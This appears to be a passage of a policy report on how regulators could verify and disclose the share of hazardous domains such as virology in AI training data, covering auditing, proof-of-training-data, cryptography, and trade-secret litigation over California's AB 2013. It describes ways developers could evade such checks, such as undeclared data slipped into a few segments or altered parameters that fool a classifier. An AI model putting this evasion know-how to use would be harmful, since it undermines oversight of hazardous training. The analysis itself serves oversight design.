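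The auditor should also draw the sample from the sequences that the developer fed to the model, because these can differ from the files on the developer's disk. Training software packs documents into sequences of fixed length and may throw away what doesn't fit. In experiments described in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), this step discarded between 30% and 44% of the text, and some languages lost more than others. Under one tokenizer, the share of Chinese in the training data was 38% higher than in the text the software had drawn. Under another, the share of Tamil was 41% lower. An audit of the files on disk could therefore describe them accurately and still give the wrong domain share for the training data.

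Some developers already keep a suitable record. Before training *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, its developers wrote the exact order of the training data to a file instead of letting the software draw documents at random. They could then report the target and actual share of each source, which differed by at most 0.13 percentage points. An auditor could draw a sample directly from such a file.

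So that the auditor can detect any later changes to the data, the developer could give the regulator a hash of the training sequences before the auditor picks a sample. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents. A matching hash proves that the data hasn't changed since the developer made the original hash, but not that the developer trained on that data.

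### China's sampling rules

China already has rules for sampling training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, covers services offered to the public. It is mainly about what the Chinese government calls "illegal and unhealthy" information. Its list of 29 risks includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and copyright infringement.

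| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Content, read by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Content, checked by software | 10% of each kind of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Provider's own assessments of its sources | 10% of the records | No use of a source with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
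| Data the provider collected itself | 1,000 items | A collection record for every item |

The first two tests in effect limit the share of one domain, banned content. A sample of 4,000 items is large enough to check that limit. If 4% of the items are unacceptable, the margin of error is about 0.6 points. For a 30% share of virology, it would be 1.4 points. But if virology made up 0.1% of the data, the assessor would expect to find just four virology documents, and the margin of error would be about as large as the share.

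A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), repeats the sampling figures and comes closer to regulating a mixture. Developers must draw each type of data from several sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of the data of that type. Assessors check these proportions in the developer's records. Developers must also label each batch of training data so that it is traceable.

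Both standards allow outside organisations to assess companies, but companies can also assess themselves. CSET, which translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's basic requirements, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are given the fierce competition among Chinese companies. The standards are therefore more useful as a model for writing a sampling rule than as evidence of how well one works. Sampling also leaves the last gap open, because a company could show assessors a clean dataset and train on another.

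### Retracing the training run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose a way to close that gap. In Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, "proof-of-training-data" means any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. Theirs has five steps:

1. The developer calculates a hash of the dataset and uses it to generate the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single document would change the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that leads to the same model.
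2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters at that moment.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier measures how well each checkpoint predicts the data that supposedly came just before it. Models remember recent data especially well for a while, so a checkpoint without this pattern is probably a fake.
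5. The verifier repeats the training between some pairs of checkpoints and sees whether the result matches. It can't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

Apart from the retraining, these tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original run when the verifier samples 1% of the data. For the 70-billion-parameter model used as an example throughout, that is about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost around $57,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had saved 18 checkpoints, as Choi and colleagues did, retraining one segment would cost about $245,000 more. The total seems affordable for a model under suspicion, but not for every model on the market.

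Choi and colleagues simulated cheating on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They also confirmed the memory effect in models of up to one billion parameters and found that it grew stronger with size. The tests caught made-up checkpoints and were good at detecting when a developer had skipped data it claimed to have used.

Hidden extra data is harder to find, and it matters more for hazardous domains. The memory test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Retraining can detect it, but only if the verifier picks the right segment. When the experiments added 5% undeclared computer code to a segment, the retrained parameters differed noticeably from the reported ones. A large addition causes a visible jump in the parameters between checkpoints, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount in a few segments would go undetected. The filtering experiments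 showed that a modest amount may be all a developer needs.

The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning either, since nobody knows in advance what text the model will generate. The verifier would also need access to comparable hardware and to the company's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust.

### Cryptography and secure hardware

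Cryptographers have looked for ways to verify a claim about data without seeing the data. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) study how a developer can prove what proportion of its training data has some characteristic, which is almost exactly the problem of verifying a domain share. Their focus was fairness, so their examples include the share of census records that describe women and the share of X-rays that come from female patients.

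One method tries to infer the share of a given kind of data from the finished model. The verifier trains 1,000 small "shadow" models on datasets with different proportions of that data, then trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from a model's first layer of parameters. In a test with census records, the classifier recognised every model trained on no women or only women. When the true share was 50%, it accepted 13% of honest developers, even though it counted anything from 40% to 60% as correct and was allowed to wrongly accept 5% of dishonest ones. The proportions tested were ten points apart, so the results don't show that it could tell 0% from 0.1%. Developers could also fool the classifier by slightly altering the first layer. Training the classifier better stopped this attack in some tests, but in others it still accepted as many as 35% of the altered models.

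Their cryptographic method is exact. The developer splits the data into two scrambled halves, each meaningless alone, and sends them to two independent servers. Together, the servers calculate the share and train the model without either seeing the data. This ties the share to the model, so the developer can't swap datasets between the two steps. Calculating the share took few resources, but training took 18 to 35 minutes and required the servers to exchange 229 to 1,438 gigabytes, even though the networks were tiny. The one for census data had three hidden layers with 32, 16 and 8 units. Duddu and colleagues therefore suggest using the classifier first and the cryptography only for appeals or spot checks, but the classifier requires training 1,000 shadow models, which would be infeasible for a large language model.

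**Secure hardware** might avoid most of this overhead. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and can sign a statement about which program it ran. A developer could train a model inside one and receive a signed record linking the hash of the data to the hash of the finished model. Duddu and colleagues mention this option but chose cryptography, and they note that the natural approaches are either hard to deploy or too slow. A regulator would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer would have to plan to use the hardware before training began.

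**Zero-knowledge proofs** let someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing its inputs. Proving a whole training run this way is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a modest image-recognition model. At that pace, proving the 18,000 steps Choi and colleagues used to train their small GPT-2 would take more than six months, and a GPT-2 step may well be harder to prove.

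Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the developer instead prove the finished model's loss on text the auditor chooses. The developer first commits to the model's parameters by sending a kind of fingerprint, and the auditor chooses the text only after that. Proofs for the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check each in under half a second.

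This doesn't show what data the developer used, but the same method can prove that a model does better on the auditor's text than an earlier version did. An auditor could choose unpublished virology papers and compare the model before and after a specialised training stage. Given how far learning spread between research papers in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, a large improvement would be good evidence of specialisation, and the auditor wouldn't have to see the parameters or the data. The developer would still have to show that the model it committed to is the one its customers use.

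### Choosing a method

| Method | What the checker needs | What it can establish | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture inference from a tokenizer | Merge list and sample text | Rough shares in the tokenizer's data | Commercial tokenizers, including GPT-4o's |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and a similar model | Weak evidence about one document | 1 billion parameters |
| Dataset inference | The same, plus similar unseen documents | Training on a collection, but not its share | 1 billion parameters |
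| Random sampling | The dataset | Shares in that dataset | No size limit in principle |
| Proof-of-training-data | Data, code, checkpoints and hardware | A link between data and model, except for small additions | 124 million parameters for simulated cheating |
| Two-server cryptography | Scrambled data and two independent servers | Exact shares and a link to the model | Tiny networks |
| Zero-knowledge proof of loss | The developer's cooperation | Performance on chosen text | 13 billion parameters |

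If a developer refuses to cooperate, a regulator can use only the first three methods, and none of them can confirm what share of the model's own training data comes from a given domain. They are better suited to deciding which developers to investigate.

If the developer cooperates, the most practical approach is probably to combine a hash of the training sequences, a random sample of a few hundred to a thousand passages, and retraining of one or two segments that the regulator picks after training ends. This would make it risky to hide a heavy concentration of hazardous data in the main run. It wouldn't reliably catch a short extra training stage, which is better checked by testing the finished model on the hazardous subject. The developer also has to save the data order and checkpoints during training, so a rule that relied on this approach would have to impose that requirement before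 training starts.

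## Trade secrets and who should see the report

The most reliable checks on a reported data mixture require the developer to show its data to someone else. Most developers resist this because they regard the mixture as a trade secret, which California law defines as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner tries to keep secret. A regulator therefore has to decide who should see the domain shares and how precise any published figures should be.

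### Why developers guard the mixture

Finding a good mixture is expensive, because developers usually train many small models on different mixtures and compare the results. The mixture that Ye and colleagues chose improved their model as much as 48% more training steps would have. A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $210 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, so a gain of that size would be worth about $100 million in computing. Leading developers would probably gain much less from seeing a rival's mixture, since they have already improved their own, but even a tenth of that sum is worth protecting.

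A rival could copy the percentages for free. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI, which makes the Grok models, claims that its datasets' sources and sizes and its cleaning methods are trade secrets, and argues that competitors would find its choice of mixture extremely valuable. For legal data, for example, many developers might use the courts' own websites, but one that also used less obvious sites could build a better legal model. It would lose that advantage once competitors learned of those sites and used them too. xAI's employees sign confidentiality agreements, and the company limits their access to datasets by role and time.

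A competitor couldn't reproduce a model from the percentages alone. It would also need similar data and filters, and the best mixture for one size of model may not be the best for another. An executive quoted in XM's *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency*, a 2024 Reuters story, compared the matter to cooking, saying that the best chefs keep part of the recipe secret.

Licences are another reason for secrecy. Contracts for private data often contain confidentiality clauses, and a domain share could reveal what those clauses protect. If one publisher's archive were a developer's only large source of virology text, the number of virology tokens would show roughly how much of the archive the developer had licensed.

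Developers also worry about lawsuits. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors accuse the companies behind Grok of training on pirated books. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta told copyright plaintiffs in another case it had used nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and that the judge doubted there were so few. When AI Accountability Lab reviewed the EU summaries in August 2026, it found that none mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

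A domain share is much less useful to a plaintiff than a list of sources, because it doesn't identify anyone's work. At most, a high virology share might persuade a journal publisher to investigate. A regulator also has little reason to protect a developer from a valid copyright claim, so a developer's fear of such claims deserves less weight than its fear of helping competitors.

### How the Commission struck its balance

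Developers made the trade-secret argument while the AI Office was drafting the EU template. The European Federation of Journalists reported that developers applied it even to information such as the total size of the training data. The European Commission received more than 430 responses to its first consultation and later took comments from 111 stakeholders into account.

The Commission's compromise, set out in paragraphs 17 to 21 of its Explanatory Notice, is to require specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law meaningfully. Otherwise, it protects commercially sensitive information about data sources and about exactly how developers select data and train their models.

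The level of detail depends on the type of source. The Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders already know about their own contracts. It asks for more about public datasets because their contents are already public.

This approach is sensible for copyright but works badly for safety. A virology publisher knows that it licensed its archive to a developer, but the regulator doesn't. No one needs to know how much of a model's training data is virology to enforce a copyright or privacy right, so publishing that share would probably fail the Commission's own test. The notice does mention researchers who study a model's risks, which gives the Commission some room to require it. But the figure seems to fit more naturally in the confidential documentation that developers already keep for the AI Office.

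Open Future, the European organisation behind the 2024 blueprint for the template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office settled for broad ranges instead of the blueprint's precise figures. Before enforcement began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* warned that acting against companies that disclosed too little could increase tensions with the United States.

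### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

In the United States, xAI made the trade-secret argument in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, and described datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI published a short, general disclosure the next day. In January it asked for an injunction to stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

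xAI's trade-secret argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. xAI argues that publication would destroy its secrets completely and that California offers nothing in return. It began developing models in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and so expected existing law to protect its investment. It also objects that developers can't mark any of the information as confidential.

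xAI argues that California is violating its free-speech rights by forcing it to make statements it would rather not make. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. xAI says the law fails any such test because consumers care how well a model performs, and only competitors could use details of its datasets. It also calls the law too vague, since a "high-level summary" might mean 100 words or 100 pages.

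Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. xAI had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and it hadn't alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

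The judge found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. Courts apply a less demanding test to laws about commercial speech. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, but an injunction requires that success be likely. He also found the vagueness claim premature and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

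xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. California replied that the company still hadn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in support of the law, which argues that courts should be lenient towards rules that give the public accurate information about commercial products. The law remains in force during the appeal, and no court has made a final ruling on xAI's constitutional claims.

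Judge Bernal's reasoning depends on disclosure helping consumers choose, whereas the share of virology in a model's data matters mainly for public safety. A US rule requiring developers to publish that share might therefore not count as regulating commercial speech, and so might face strict scrutiny. But it would have a stronger purpose than AB 2013, which xAI itself complains doesn't make developers warn the public about dangers.

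Confidential reports would probably be easier to defend in court. They would address xAI's confidentiality objection, and the judge distinguished AB 2013 from laws that require companies to report to the government. The regulator should probably announce beforehand which figures it will publish, because the Supreme Court found in *Monsanto* that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret, but not for data the company had submitted without such a promise.

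AB 2013 also exempts systems that developers use only for security and integrity. A rule on hazardous domains couldn't copy that exemption, since attackers can use defensive skills too.

### The argument for openness

Open Future argues in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that companies exaggerate the risk to their trade secrets. It says properly completed summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets, because the major developers all pretrain on essentially the same public data. It expects their lists of the most-crawled websites to be almost identical and suspects that some companies are reluctant to admit this.

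This is a good argument for publishing lists of sources, but it hardly applies to proportions. If every developer has the same web pages, they can differ only in how they filter and combine those pages and in what private data they add. So if Open Future is right about sources, the mixture is more valuable.

Two academics and Mozilla's head of AI policy argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) that well-funded companies should be able to produce good summaries, since small teams have done so without being overburdened. They are right about the effort, but small research teams usually have less to lose if a competitor reads their summaries.

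In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's training mixture, which was 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages linked from Reddit, 8% for each of two collections of books and 3% Wikipedia. In 2023, it withheld all details of how it built GPT-4's dataset, citing competition and safety. OpenAI stayed ahead of most rivals for several years after publishing GPT-3's mixture, so the figures can't have been enough to let them catch up, though it had far fewer serious competitors then.

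Some developers still publish this information. NVIDIA's technical reports on its Nemotron models give the shares of categories such as web pages, code and mathematics in each training phase, and NVIDIA has released trillions of tokens of the data. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, trained the largest Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens of openly available data and released the code for preparing it. Like the report on Soofi S, these reports don't give a share for virology, though outsiders can classify the released data.

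These developers have unusual incentives. NVIDIA sells the chips that other companies use for training, so it can profit when they train more models. The Swiss project has a public mission. xAI and OpenAI, by contrast, sell access to their models and would help direct competitors by disclosing their training data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) suggests that voluntary disclosure isn't spreading. The average developer scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers also changed some of the questions. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. A regulator that relied on voluntary disclosure would therefore learn little about companies such as xAI and Midjourney.

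### How much a few shares reveal

A safety regulator needs only a few narrow shares of the training mixture. Suppose a general developer reports 0.1% virology, 0.05% hazardous chemistry and 0.5% offensive cybersecurity. A competitor learns nothing about how the developer divided the other 99.35% between languages, code, mathematics and ordinary web pages, the proportions that matter most for a general product. xAI's arguments are therefore much weaker against reporting a few narrow shares than against reporting the full mixture.

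Narrow categories are better than broad ones for both protecting trade secrets and informing a regulator. The share of training data that is source code is commercially valuable information, because coding is one of the main uses of language models. The share that consists of offensive security tools is less valuable to most competitors and more useful to a regulator.

The other fields on a reporting form can reveal more than the share itself. If a developer publishes a virology share of 0.1% and a total of 30 billion virology tokens, anyone can divide the total by the share and learn that it trained the model on 30 trillion tokens. The EU template would show only "over 10 trillion". An outsider who also knew that training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP could use the approximation compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens to estimate that the model has about 1.7 trillion parameters. A developer should therefore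 publish either the share or the number of domain tokens, and give both only to the regulator.

Publishing exact shares would do the most commercial harm to the developers that the rule is meant to find. Specialised developers have the strongest objection. For a company that sells a protein-design model, the share of viral sequences may be central to its product, and a competitor could learn a lot from seeing it for each training stage. Even a general developer might reveal its plans if its published share of security data rose from 0.5% in one model to 5% in the next.

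### Four ways to report

The table compares four designs. The ratings are rough judgements, and they assume that developers report honestly.

| Design | Commercial cost | Public accountability | Usefulness as a flag | Help to people seeking dangerous models or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shares, published | High for specialists, low to medium for others | High | High | High for downloadable models |
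| Bands, published | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Exact shares, confidential | Low unless they leak | Low | High | Low unless they leak |
| Yes/no statement, certified by an auditor | Low | Low to medium | Medium | Low to medium |

Publishing the exact share of each kind of training data would let researchers compare models and challenge implausible figures. It would also let someone with bad intentions rank downloadable models by their share of viral sequences and try the highest first. This ranking would be a poor guide to the capabilities of language models, and a model's name or test results may be just as informative. But the capabilities of protein models depend more directly on their training data, so the ranking could save that person a lot of testing.

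Publicly naming the datasets would be riskier than publishing the shares. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model is getting good data. If they are right, a public list of each developer's best virology sources would make retraining easier. The regulator should know if a developer holds restricted pathogen data, but announcing it publicly would help thieves find it.

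Publication doesn't guarantee accountability either. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt et al., 2026) compares data disclosures to nutrition labels and criticises policymakers for paying too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Most people wouldn't know what to do with the information that 0.3% of a model's training data is virology. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that mandates won't produce accountability while developers' practices and reasons stay hidden. A regulator can at least ask a developer why it included the material.

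Reporting in bands would hide some of the commercial detail. The most useful version would give domain compute instead of the share, with bands below 10^22 FLOP, from 10^22 to 10^23, and above 10^23, so that the top band matches the trigger in the domain-compute rule. If outsiders knew that a model in the middle band took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, they could work out only that its share was between 0.2% and 2%. For a model in the top band that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, they could work out only that the share was above about 0.03%. The public, including people who might misuse the models, would still see which ones deserved a closer look.

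**Confidential reports** are the most useful to a regulator because they can include the exact shares for each stage, the error rates and the developer's reasons. However, the public has to trust the regulator to act on them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams could inspect the data itself without taking copies, which would reduce the risk of leaks. Otherwise, the regulator would hold a file showing which models had the most hazardous training data, and would have to protect it very carefully.

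**A certified yes/no statement** would say only whether the model's domain compute exceeded the trigger. Even xAI seems to find this kind of answer acceptable, since on several of AB 2013's questions, such as whether a dataset contains personal information, it objects only if California wants more than "yes" or "no". But a model just below the trigger would get the same "no" as one far below it, so the statement would be little help in deciding which to examine first. Publishing a "yes" would also identify the models with the most hazardous data. Publishing only the "no" answers wouldn't solve this, because readers would infer which models had a "yes".

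The best arrangement is probably for companies to send exact domain shares to the regulator in confidence and for an auditor to check them. After finishing any tests on a model, the regulator could publish the model's band, unless the tests revealed a dangerous skill and anyone could download the model. Meanwhile, it could publish summary figures, such as how many models it had flagged and how widely shares varied among the largest ones. Researchers could then judge whether domain shares distinguish models well enough to justify the rule, without seeing any one company's figure.

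### The burden on small and open developers

Developers of the smallest models wouldn't have to measure anything under the domain-compute rule. Domain compute can't exceed total training compute, so no model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can meet the trigger. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, that exempts training runs costing up to about $70,000. The exemption would shrink if the regulator set a much lower trigger for viral sequences, as it might have to for protein models.

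Above that level, the computing cost of measurement is small. Labelling 15 trillion tokens with a classifier the size of WebOrganizer's would cost about $3,000 at the same price. Expert time is likely to cost more. Checking a sample of flagged documents takes most of a working week, and a small developer may not employ anyone who can recognise hazardous virology. The regulator could help by supplying the classifier and paying for a shared panel of experts.

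An auditor's check would also be cheaper for smaller models, because their share has to be higher to meet the trigger. If a random sample contains nothing from the hazardous domain, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share is below the trigger after reading the following number of passages:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Share that meets the trigger | Passages to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
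| 10^24 | 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 5 × 10^24 | 2% | 149 | 5 hours |
| 10^25 | 1% | 299 | 10 hours |

Developers with some hazardous material would need larger samples, and specialists would need a proper estimate. A fixed annual audit fee would still be unfair to a small laboratory, so the fee should depend on the work involved.

Disclosure rules can put more open developers at a disadvantage. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* warns that scrutiny may shift towards those who open up their datasets and away from companies that publish vague descriptions. AB 2013 does not ease this problem, since it has no general exemption for small companies or for models with downloadable weights, according to Popular AI.

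A regulator could reward openness by letting developers who publish their training data submit a link to it and the number of times they used each part. The regulator would then run the classifier itself. Keeping the resulting share confidential would achieve little, because anyone could calculate it from the same data. A developer who releases the weights but not the data should file, before release, the same confidential report as a closed company.
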